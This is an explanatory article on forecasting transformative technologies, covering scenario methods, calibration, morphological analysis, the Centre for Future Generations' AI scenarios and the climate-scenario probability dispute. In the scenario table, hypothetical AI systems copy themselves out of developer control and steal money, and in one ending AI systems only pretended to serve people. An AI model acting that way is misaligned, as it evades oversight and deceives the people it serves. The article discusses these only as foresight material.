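# Forecasting the long-run consequences of transformative technologies, including advanced AI

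## What it means to forecast the consequences of a technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a new technology will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how society will change as a result. Companies do it to plan products. Governments have a harder task because a ministry may have to decide this year whether to fund a technology, restrict it or build infrastructure for it, while most effects of the decision will appear only decades later.

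The stakes are highest with a transformative technology, one whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Advanced AI is the current candidate. Much recent forecasting concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use it for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; the human authors directed the work and checked claims and citations.)

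### From capability to consequence

A forecast about a technology's consequences rests on separate claims about what the technology can do, how widely it will be used, and how it will affect society. Any one of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinctions for AI. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people build it into widely used products, and later still it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. These stages can be far apart. In historical studies they cite, the productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. Some forecasts that seem to conflict are therefore compatible. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may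 both turn out to be right.

The American motor car is a useful case because its early promoters wrote down what they expected. They predicted its capabilities well. James Flink, in *The Car Culture*, found that predictions of a cheap, reliable car for the masses became common shortly after 1900, when no such car existed. In 1905, 27 of 34 entrants finished an 870-mile tour through New England, and in 1908 Ford introduced the Model T.

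Some early forecasters correctly predicted that car use would grow but got the date wrong. In late 1900 Albert Pope, then the country's leading maker of bicycles and cars, predicted that within ten years the large cities would have more automobiles than they then had horses. American cities had between three and three and a half million horses at the start of the century, according to *Urban Pollution-Many Long Years Ago*, a 1970s article in American Heritage. By 1910 the whole United States had about 458,500 registered motor vehicles. Pope's date was too early, though not by much. Scientific American's *The Motor Vehicle, 1917* places the replacement of the horse as standard transport in roughly the decade after 1907. Others failed to foresee the growth in use at all, including a writer in *Lippincott's Magazine* who doubted that the car would spread widely because Americans loved horses.

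The consequences of the car were harder to forecast. In 1899 a contributor to *Scientific American* promised that cars would make city streets "clean, dustless and odorless" and remove much of the nervous strain of city life. Others expected congestion and parking problems to disappear, since a car took up half the space of a horse-drawn vehicle. These hopes were reasonable, given that New York's horses dropped an estimated 2.5 million pounds of manure a day, and the flies that bred in it carried disease. American Heritage recounts that cars did at first bring cleaner streets, fewer flies and faster traffic, but as their number grew, smog settled over New York and Los Angeles. Flink writes that nobody foresaw exhaust becoming a more dangerous pollutant than manure, or mass ownership costing more per head than any conceivable system of trolleys and railways, once fuel, roads, insurance and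 accidents are counted. "Nobody" may be too strong, and both accounts come from a decade preoccupied with smog, but the predictions they quote are clearly optimistic.

The promoters seem to have compared one car with one horse. The harms came from many millions of cars, and from what people did once they had them, such as living far from work. The promoters did foresee the suburbs, but they expected suburbs to cure the slums.

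### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Pope made a *forecast*, a statement about what will happen. Forecasts can include a probability, though his did not. A *projection* is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held, with no claim that they will. Climate modellers, for example, simulate how the climate would respond to an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions, without having to believe that the world will follow that path. The World Bank notes on its climate portal that a projection becomes a prediction once somebody calls it "most likely".

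A *conditional forecast* is a probability for one event given that another event or policy occurs. The chain from capability to consequence is a string of these. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a capability will exist within twenty years, a 50% chance of wide use if it does, and a 25% chance of serious harm if use is wide. With the vertical bar read as "given":

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(wide use | capability) × P(harm | wide use) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10

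The first number is misleading on its own. The calculation also assumes that a technology can cause harm only through wide use. This assumption suits the car better than AI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it.

Policymakers most need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen with and without a given policy. A 20% chance of some event tells an official little about whether a particular action would change that chance. But an ordinary conditional probability mixes the policy's effect, which the official wants to know, with what the policy's adoption reveals about the world. If governments restrict a technology only after alarming accidents, for example, harm may be more probable given a restriction than given none, even though the restriction helps. One forecast in each pair can also never be checked,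 because the government either adopts the policy or does not.

A *scenario* is a coherent, step-by-step account of one way the future could go. Under the definition in the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, a scenario must be plausible and based on consistent assumptions about the main driving forces, but it need not be likely. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these questions to predictive, explorative and normative thinking.

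In 1900, a *predictive scenario* for the car would have been a planner's best guess at how American transport would develop. A set of *exploratory scenarios* might have included one with private cars everywhere, another with electric trolleys still the main transport in cities, and a third with motor trucks and buses working alongside the railways. They are meant to widen thinking, since a planner has to prepare for several plausible futures and "not just the one we expect" (*The Current state of scenario development*, 2007). A *normative scenario* starts from a future somebody wants. Flink thought that trucks, buses and rail together made the most efficient system, and a planner who agreed could have worked backwards from that system to the taxes and street plans it required.

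Writers disagree about whether a best guess counts as a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues include best guesses because many practitioners do, but they concede that the early scenario writers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have rejected this.

### What a probability adds

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on precautions that would fully prevent a $20 billion loss. If it cares only about the average outcome, it should spend the money when the probability of the loss exceeds 1/20, or 5%. In general, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Knowing only that the loss "could happen" does not help, because the phrase fits both 1% and 30%, which call for opposite decisions. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) says that weighing probability against impact was, until recently, the most common approach among security and intelligence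 experts. It also criticises this approach, and whether planners should do without probabilities is still disputed.

Probabilities also make forecasts checkable. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and 40 of the events occur. Ada gives every event 40%. Ben gives 10% to the 50 events he thinks unlikely and 70% to the other 50. Five events in the first group occur, and 35 in the second. Cora sorts the events as Ben does but answers no for the first group and yes for the second, which amounts to giving them 0% and 100%.

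| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Events that occurred | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40% for all 100 | 40 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 10% for 50; 70% for 50 | 5; 35 | 0.15 |
| Cora | 0% for 50; 100% for 50 | 5; 35 | 0.20 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Ada is perfectly calibrated but of little use as a forecaster, because she cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. Cora can, but she is overconfident. Five events she called impossible happened, and 15 she called certain did not. Ben distinguishes likely from unlikely events as well as Cora does, and his only advantage over her is that his probabilities also reflect how unsure he is.

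Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many questions whose outcomes are known. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer will occur. A single forecast provides almost no evidence about calibration unless the forecaster claimed to be nearly certain.

### Why transformative technologies are hard cases

An insurer prices a policy by counting accidents among similar drivers. These comparable past cases are called a *reference class*. For changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the class perhaps contains only the Industrial Revolution itself and the adoption of farming. Forecasters therefore turn to smaller changes, and their forecasts depend on which ones they choose. Electrification suggests that AI will take decades to change the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months,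 which suggests a faster change, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory.

A technology's effects also influence its later development and use. Flink describes how most American states spent car registration fees on improving roads, which presumably made cars more useful and brought in more fees. This feedback loop could be tighter with AI, because systems that help with AI research could speed up the development of their successors, and capable systems might help organise their own deployment. Trends measured before AI systems start doing these things may not hold afterwards.

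Human choices affect every step between a technology and its consequences. The car, for example, developed differently in Europe and the United States. European governments subsidised heavy vehicles fit for military use, which held back the light family car, and Morris, the leading British maker, installed a moving assembly line in 1934, two decades after Ford. Studying engines would not have revealed these differences. A forecast can also change people's choices, an effect known as *reflexivity*. A warning that persuades a government to act may look years later like a mistaken forecast.

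Long time horizons also make forecasts less certain and delay any check on their accuracy. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats projections to 2030 as reasonable and later ones as increasingly murky, because 2035 will depend on what happens in 2030, and 2040 on what happens in 2035. A probability given today for an event in 2050 can't be scored until then. Forecasters of AGI therefore have no track record on the event itself, as Sarma and colleagues stress, and good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over.

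When these difficulties combine, planners speak of *deep uncertainty*, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. This is worse than ordinary risk, such as a bet on a fair roulette wheel, where the gambler knows the exact odds. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert et al., 2024) describes a family of methods for informing decisions under deep uncertainty.

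### The Collingridge dilemma

Better forecasts are more urgent because societies often cannot wait for a technology's effects and then correct them, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling set out his reasoning in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

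In the car's first decade, American lawmakers could have imposed almost any rule on what was still a small industry, but they regulated the problems they could see, speeding and reckless driving. By the time smog appeared, whole suburbs depended on the car. Still, Flink doubts that foresight would have changed much, because Americans believed that the market or some later invention would repair any damage.

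*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and questions whether they still hold for present-day research. Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless. Genus and Stirling explain that he advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer choices they can later correct, such as many small plants instead of a few very large, specialised ones. This limits the damage from wrong forecasts, whereas better forecasting would only make them less frequent.

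### Where the methods came from

Organised forecasting of this sort grew out of American defence planning after the Second World War. At RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, Herman Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. He called them "scenarios", a word he borrowed from the film business. No one had fought such a war, so there were no past cases from which to calculate frequencies. Kahn wanted planners to work through, step by step, how a crisis could come about and what each side could do at each point to divert it. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, where he applied the technique to social forecasting and public policy. Gaston Berger was meanwhile developing normative scenarios in France to guide public policy, according to the encyclopedia article *Scenario planning*.

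The Delphi method also came from RAND, where Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others devised it in the 1950s to collect expert judgement without letting rank and eloquence sway the result, as they can in a committee. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then show them a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons for outlying ones, and invite them to revise their own, usually over several rounds. In the first application, in 1951, specialists took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. In the 1960s Helmer and Theodore Gordon used the method for long-range forecasts of science and technology.

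The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because its members voted on technologies that the executive branch and industry understood far better than they did. The office was meant to give them early indications of the probable benefits and harms of new applications of technology. A board drawn equally from both parties and both chambers oversaw it. The office's staff consulted outside experts and affected groups, and generally set out policy options without recommending one. Congress withdrew its funding in 1995, and the office closed that September.

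## How sets of alternative futures are built

Exploratory scenarios come in sets, and planners have to choose which futures to include. A team that writes down what comes to mind may produce several versions of the future it already expects. Planners therefore use methods that help them find futures they would not otherwise have thought of.

### Two uncertainties, four futures

The best-known approach comes from the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack and other planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s. In a 1985 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Wack advised planners to separate what is already determined from what is still uncertain. For example, he wrote that after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, floods downstream are certain within days. Every scenario should include developments of this kind, and the scenarios should differ only in what is still uncertain.

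In the version now common in workshops, the team picks the two most important uncertainties, gives each two opposite outcomes, and combines these into four futures. The team then writes a story of how the present could lead to each one. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) cites a 1995 article by Paul Schoemaker for this two-by-two method. Shell's team instead worked with two families of futures.

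Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified version of Shell's exercise, set in 1972. The two uncertainties in it are whether the oil-producing countries act together and whether the Middle East stays at peace.

| | Region at peace | Region at war |
|---|---|---|
| **Producers act together** | The future Shell expected | An importing country resupplies its ally, and the producers impose an embargo |
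| **Producers divided** | Oil keeps flowing and economies grow | Not written out |

Shell's scenarios dealt with oil supply and the producers' revenues and did not centre on a war. When the embargo came in October 1973, Shell's managers had already worked through a scenario in which supply was disrupted, though this alone does not show that it improved their decisions.

Four futures are easy to remember and discuss, but they are organised around only two uncertainties, and all others become background. A team that chose oil prices and new drilling technology as its two uncertainties in 1972 might have produced four scenarios, none of which included an embargo.

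### Morphological analysis

The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed a method for problems with more than two important dimensions. In morphological analysis, the team lists the factors that matter, gives each a few possible states and considers every combination. For AI, a team might choose these five factors:

- progress stalls, continues steadily or accelerates;
- one, a few or many companies lead;
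- the best models are secret, for sale or free to download;
- the United States and China cooperate, compete or race;
- developers control their systems poorly, partly or well.

Five factors with three states each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. The team then looks for pairs of states that cannot occur together. Suppose it decides that stalled progress rules out an arms race. The other three factors can each take any of their three states, so this pair appears in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and removing them leaves 216. Suppose the team also decides that a single company cannot stay ahead when the best models are free to download. This second pair also appears in 27 combinations, but three of them contain the first pair and have already been removed, so 192 remain.

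Checking pairs of factors takes less work than checking every full combination. Five factors with three states each form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of states, so the team makes 90 judgements instead of 243. With ten factors, it would make 405 instead of 59,049. Finally, the team picks a few surviving combinations that differ widely and writes a story for each.

The same efficiency magnifies the effect of mistakes. Wrongly judging one pair of states incompatible removes 27 futures at once, and nobody looks at them again. The check can also miss combinations of three states that are compatible in pairs but impossible together.

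### Tracing consequences

A combination of states describes a world but leaves open what life in it would be like. For this, planners draw a consequence tree, or its circular version, the futures wheel, which the American futurist Jerome Glenn devised in 1971. They write a change in the middle, surround it with its direct effects, and then ask what each of those effects would cause in turn. Here is part of a tree for a world in which AI writes most software:

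| Direct effect | Second-order effect | Third-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hire fewer junior programmers | Fewer people gain the experience they need to become senior programmers | Years later, few people can check the software that AI writes |
| Software becomes much cheaper | Small firms order programs they could not afford before | More daily business depends on code that no person has read |
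| The same AI systems find security flaws | Attackers break into poorly protected firms and town halls | The victims buy protection from AI companies, which profit from a problem they helped to create |

Several of these links appear in *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. As parts of a story, they are not evidence that events would go this way. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, a third-order effect, which depends on three links, has a chance of 0.7³, or about 34%. If every event has three effects, the tree grows to 39 effects after three steps, most of them guesses.

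Effects can also cancel out. Cheaper software might increase demand so much that companies hire more programmers. The branches also interact. For example, a shortage of experienced programmers would make it harder to repair the damage from attacks, a connection that readers would miss if they took the table one row at a time.

The starting point also affects which futures are found. The car's early promoters seem to have thought of one car replacing one horse, which would have led them to draw a tree of consequences with benefits such as clean streets. Starting from "most families own a car" would have been better, and might have helped them foresee traffic jams, though perhaps not smog.

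The tree of consequences also depends on the surrounding world. In CFG's scenario of stalled progress, coding agents become a routine tool for software teams by mid-2026. In its arms-race scenario, entry-level programming jobs start to disappear within a year of that date. Planners therefore need a set of different worlds in which to trace consequences.

### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

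CFG published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* in July 2025 to give policymakers, especially European ones, a set of futures against which to test their plans. The method CFG describes is an unusually open version of morphological analysis, which makes the set a good case for seeing where people building scenarios have to make choices.

The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Each remaining factor has only two states, yes or no.

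| Factor | "Yes" means that |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does office tasks of more than five steps on its own |
| Automated AI research | AI can make AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent catastrophic attacks and large-scale election manipulation |
| Scalable alignment | Developers can give AI their own goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
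| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments run projects worth over $10 billion to win a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to limits |

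Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG's staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest by storyline into about ten groups.

Some of the deletions are open to challenge. CFG ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because governments would probably not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. But governments might race because they *expect* automated research, or because they want AI for hacking. This happens in CFG's own story, where the American president launches a secret national project in 2026 after seeing a model find unknown flaws in widely used software, about a year before AI agents dramatically speed up research. A yes-or-no factor records whether something happens but not when, so the analysis leaves out the order of events.

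CFG also ruled out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead, unless there is a multilateral agreement. The two contradict each other if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else, both definitions hold, because a trailing American developer is less than a year ahead. Ruling out the combination therefore removed a Chinese lead from the set, apparently by accident.

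In another case, CFG deliberately left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a sensible use of limited space, but it means that large-scale misuse of such models in the finished scenarios is not evidence that it would happen.

The result is five scenarios, each with two endings set between 2028 and 2032.

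| Scenario | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| **Plateau:** good training data runs out and progress slows | *A bright winter:* investment collapses, but modest AI tools spread and people have time to adapt | *Decentralised mayhem:* researchers break the safeguards of an open model, and hackers use the uncensored versions that spread online |
| **Big AI:** a few American companies sell capable agents that still need supervision | *The agent economy:* European and open alternatives keep the market competitive | *Silicon blackmail:* the companies can hurt Europe by threatening to leave |
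| **Diplomacy:** an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000, which alarms governments | *Licensed utopia:* researchers learn to detect deception in AI, and a treaty licenses a few companies | *Unstable pause:* safety research lags and great-power rivalry wears the pause down |
| **Arms race:** the US and China run secret state-backed projects | *Hot war:* China invades Taiwan, and largely automated forces escalate | *Multipolar world:* a nuclear standoff ends in a truce that outside auditors monitor |
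| **Take-off:** AI improves itself faster and faster | *The cognitive revolution:* material scarcity ends and machines take over much of government | *Loss of control:* AI systems only pretended to serve people |

CFG introduces the set with two contrasts, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. These give four combinations for five scenarios. Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off all depend on AI that speeds up its own research, so all three involve fast progress and at least two must share a combination. They differ mainly in how governments respond, which neither contrast captures. A team using only these two contrasts could easily have missed one of the three.

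Twenty outside experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry. It says Delphi inspired the process, but the experts discussed the drafts together online, without Delphi's anonymity. The first draft of Arms race led only to open conflict. CFG added the truce as a second ending after experts argued that the rivals might settle into a long standoff.

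The group included two members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the detailed forecast *AI 2027*, and CFG used that forecast's estimates as an upper limit on computing power. So agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation of either.

CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it because it wanted readers to take every scenario seriously. It did include numerical projections to make the scenarios easier to compare. The computing power used in the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold a year in Take-off, before a gradual slowdown that CFG builds into every scenario. At the starting rates, the largest run in Take-off would use about five times as much computing power as the largest in Plateau after five years.

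### Other sets of AI scenarios

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used many more factors. Four of their 14 factors have four states and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian and colleagues asked AI researchers, risk specialists and others to rate how likely each state was and how great its impact would be. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many respondents found hard to judge.

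Nobody can read 15 million futures. Kilian and colleagues therefore averaged the ratings for pairs of states and had a clustering algorithm sort 1,120 pairs into four groups. From these they wrote four futures:

- *Balancing Act*, in which progress is slow and countries turn inward;
- *Accelerating Change*, in which powerful companies transform society faster than institutions can manage;
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, in which many modest AI systems become hard to control together;
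- *Emergence*, in which AI makes a sudden leap in an Asian country during an arms race.

The procedure is a doubtful way to build a coherent story, although it looks more rigorous than CFG's. The algorithm grouped states that experts had scored similarly, whether or not one would lead to the other. The averages are also poor guides to likelihood. Experts rated AGI at 0.51 and a competitive transition to advanced AI at 0.55, and the study assigns the pair 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not exceed 0.51, and it would be only 0.28 if the two were independent. The ratings cannot be read as probabilities, because respondents gave 42% to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 66% to it arriving in 20 to 40 years and 43% to a later date, a total of 151%.

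Both sets nonetheless vary the speed of progress, the number of actors with advanced AI, the rivalry between countries, the strength of governance and the quality of safety techniques. They leave out different futures. Kilian and colleagues have none built around an international agreement. CFG has none built around the interaction of many modest systems, and none in which the decisive advance happens in Asia. Kilian and colleagues do include an Asian breakthrough, although they acknowledge a strong Western bias among their respondents.

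CFG notes that the British government's scenarios for AI in 2030 also came from morphological analysis. The Government Office for Science varied AI's capability, ownership, safety and extent of use, along with the geopolitical setting. One of its five futures, *AI Disappoints*, resembles CFG's Plateau. Another, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, centres on job losses, which CFG dropped as a factor. A ministry of labour would probably find the British set more useful for that reason, while a foreign ministry would probably get more use from CFG's.

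### What a set can show

A good set of futures can show that a policy's success depends on one particular future. In CFG's *The agent economy*, the EU requires publicly funded AI models to be open, which helps Europe resist pressure from American companies. In *Decentralised mayhem*, criminals use an open model to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. An official who reads both can see that an openness rule needs a plan for cyber defence, without knowing which future is more likely.

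A published list of factors also lets outsiders find what the team overlooked. For example, readers can compare CFG's definitions with its deletions and see that a Chinese front-runner is missing. This would have been much harder if CFG had published ten stories without the list.

The number of scenarios that share a feature does not show how probable that feature is. Six of CFG's ten endings follow from fast progress, but this does not give fast progress a 60% chance. CFG declines to give likelihoods, yet it lists among its main findings that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". That may well be true, but the scenarios cannot support it, because CFG chose which ones to write. Any single combination of factors is also less likely than it may seem to a reader. If nine independent factors each had an 80% chance of taking their likelier state, the chance that all nine would do so would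 be 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

A set can cover every combination of answers and still be incomplete, because it may leave out relevant questions. CFG's 512 combinations cover all the possible answers to its nine questions, but CFG considered other developments and set them aside: a global recession, a public belief that AI is conscious, and a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips. Taiwan reappears in the Arms race stories, but widespread belief in AI consciousness, which CFG thought would mainly affect the chances of a treaty, shapes none of the five scenarios.

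### Can machines make the set more varied?

A workshop usually produces three to five stories, and repeating it whenever conditions change is expensive. Language models can draft stories in seconds, but Abdelwahed and colleagues cite earlier findings that such stories often contradict themselves and that invented facts make them less credible.

There is little evidence on how language models affect the variety of scenarios people write. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites research in which language-model assistants made human forecasters 23% more accurate without making their forecasts more alike. This is mildly reassuring, but it concerns individual forecasts and does not show that a language model would help a team write a wider set of scenarios.

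Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues built, generates scenarios by search and contains no language model. An analyst lists the events that could happen, what must be true before each one, what each one changes and what the actors want. The program then searches all chains of events up to a chosen length. It rejects chains that contradict themselves, contain actions without a motive, do not affect the organisation's concerns or end in the future the organisation already expects. It returns one story for each different ending among the remaining chains. Polyscene does not rank the chains, so familiar futures get no advantage. An earlier program from IBM ranked its chains by how likely experts thought the events were.

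In the simplified Shell example, 14 chains of up to three events are possible, but only the embargo story and the growth story are acceptable. No acceptable chain of that length leads to divided producers in a region at war. The two-axis method includes that outcome anyway and leaves the writer to invent events that lead to it.

The researchers also ran Polyscene on possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, Polyscene returned eight endings. Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one of these endings. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

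The starting data already classed seven pairs as tense or hostile, including all three that went to war, so the program's rules only narrowed seven candidates to five. Five pairs chosen at random from the full set would include all three wars only about 2% of the time, but that figure overstates the achievement because the rules started with those seven. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not as a separate test.

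The stories were less accurate than their endings. In the one that ends with war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help and threatens Russia before Russia attacks. The 2022 invasion did not come about that way, so a government that used this story to look for warning signs would have watched for the wrong ones.

The limit on events also excludes some futures. With five events, no story has Russia fighting Ukraine while Iran fights the United States, a combination that occurred in June 2025. Raising the limit to seven allows that ending and increases the number of endings from eight to 11. In a separate test on shipping routes, five events were too few for delays around the Suez Canal to stop a factory, although the diversion of ships from the Red Sea stopped several European car and tyre plants in January 2024.

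Longer chains still cannot include an event that is missing from the analyst's list. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail. Polyscene could not have produced that story because the railway was not in its list of events. A language model might help by suggesting events that the analyst forgot, while a program like Polyscene could check whether the resulting stories are consistent. Abdelwahed and colleagues did not test this combination.

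## The dispute over scenarios without probabilities

By the time CFG published its AI scenarios without likelihoods, climate researchers had been arguing for more than twenty years about whether leaving out likelihoods helps or misleads readers. Their dispute began with a set of emissions scenarios from 2000. So many people worked with those scenarios that both sides could later see how readers had used them.

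### Forty scenarios and no best guess

The emissions paths that climate modellers feed into their simulations depend on population, incomes and energy use over a century. The IPCC asked a team of researchers to supply these paths for its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, or SRES. The team began with four storylines. *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) describes them as lying on two axes, like the four futures of a scenario workshop. The world becomes either more global or more regional, and it puts either economic growth or the environment first. The team then used six computer models to turn the storylines into 40 scenarios, none of which includes new policies to limit climate change.

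The IPCC gave no probabilities for the 40 scenarios and declared that none was the most likely or a best guess. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, traces this decision to Shell's method, in which planners usually avoid numbers. In 2100, the world emits about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in the main scenario of the A2 storyline, but about 5 billion in the main scenario of B1. Using the full set of scenarios, climate modellers calculated that the planet would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The top of the IPCC's previous range was 3.5°C.

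An official could not tell from this range whether 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in 2001 that readers would guess the probabilities themselves. The IPCC (2007) summarised both sides of the dispute and reported that Schneider and a group led by John Reilly expected users to pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely.

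In July 2001 the climate scientists Wigley and Raper tried to turn the IPCC's warming range into probabilities in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They had no probabilities for emissions, so they openly gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight. They combined each scenario with 25 values for climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and with five values for each of three other uncertain quantities. This required 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. The resulting distribution gave a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C and a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C.

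This was useful because the most extreme warming requires both high emissions and a sensitive climate, and a range alone doesn't show how rarely the two coincide. But the only basis for the equal weights was that the IPCC had refused to supply others. If the SRES team had written ten more scenarios with heavy coal use, the calculated chance of severe warming would have risen even though nothing in the world had changed. Wigley and Raper acknowledged that the assumption needed more work.

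Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the SRES authors, answered Schneider in *Nature* with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They held that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. According to the IPCC's summary, they and others also argued that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to social and economic trends in the later part of the century, and that no method for doing so over a hundred years was accepted widely enough to pass the IPCC's review. The second argument is much weaker than the first, since it would no longer hold once researchers agreed on a method.

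The defenders also made their own case less clear. They called the six main scenarios "equally sound" and denied that this meant equally likely, but never explained what it did mean. Schenk and Lensink found that the SRES report elsewhere treats its scenarios as "equally possible". They also found that some of its authors, writing separately, described B2 as a world of "dynamics-as-usual", which sounds very much like a best guess. Schenk and Lensink asked how policymakers were supposed to manage if even the authors struggled.

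### Starting from the policy

Nakicenovic soon helped to propose a way around the dispute. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) described a procedure they call "predict-then-act", in which experts first agree on probabilities and officials then choose the policy with the best expected result. They observed that both sides were arguing about the first step, and suggested reversing the order and starting from the available policies.

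Suppose a coastal town is considering a flood barrier. Under predict-then-act, its engineers would first agree on a probability distribution for sea-level rise. Under the alternative, they simulate the barrier in thousands of futures and look for what the futures where it performs badly have in common. Perhaps the barrier fails mainly when the sea rises by more than a metre and storms also become stronger. The town can then ask whether a cheap addition, such as foundations that could carry a higher wall, would remove the weakness. If not, it can ask how probable that combination would have to be before another design would be better.

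The town still has to judge likelihood, but only whether the probability of one combination of events is above or below a threshold. In an earlier study that Lempert and colleagues cite, the choice of a near-term strategy for cutting emissions depended largely on two such judgements, about the chance of drastic climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate. The other uncertainties in the study hardly affected the choice.

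Lempert and colleagues do not claim their approach is more objective. Analysts still choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to test, and they will miss any weakness that appears only in futures they leave out. Lempert and colleagues also concede that predict-then-act takes less computing and probably serves officials better where science can define the problem tightly, or where there are few ways to hedge. Their approach is most useful to someone with a particular decision to make. The SRES team wrote for thousands of readers with different decisions, so it had no single policy to start from.

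### How a high-end scenario became the expected one

In 2011 researchers published a successor set of four scenarios, each named after the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences would be trapping in 2100. In the highest, RCP8.5, this is 8.5 watts per square metre. *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, a 2014 presentation by van Vuuren and Riahi, describes RCP8.5 as a world of 12 billion people that turns towards coal. Carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold.

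The researchers who chose RCP8.5 meant it as a worst case, according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026). It was at about the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios (those without further climate policy) then available. But many people came to present it as "business as usual", the course the world would follow if governments did nothing more. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

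Misreading RCP8.5 as the expected course also more than doubles the apparent progress in limiting warming. Compared with RCP8.5, a scenario based on current policies appears to avoid about 1.7°C of warming by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues think the average of the baseline scenarios, about 3.5°C, is a fairer comparison, and against that the improvement is about 0.7°C.

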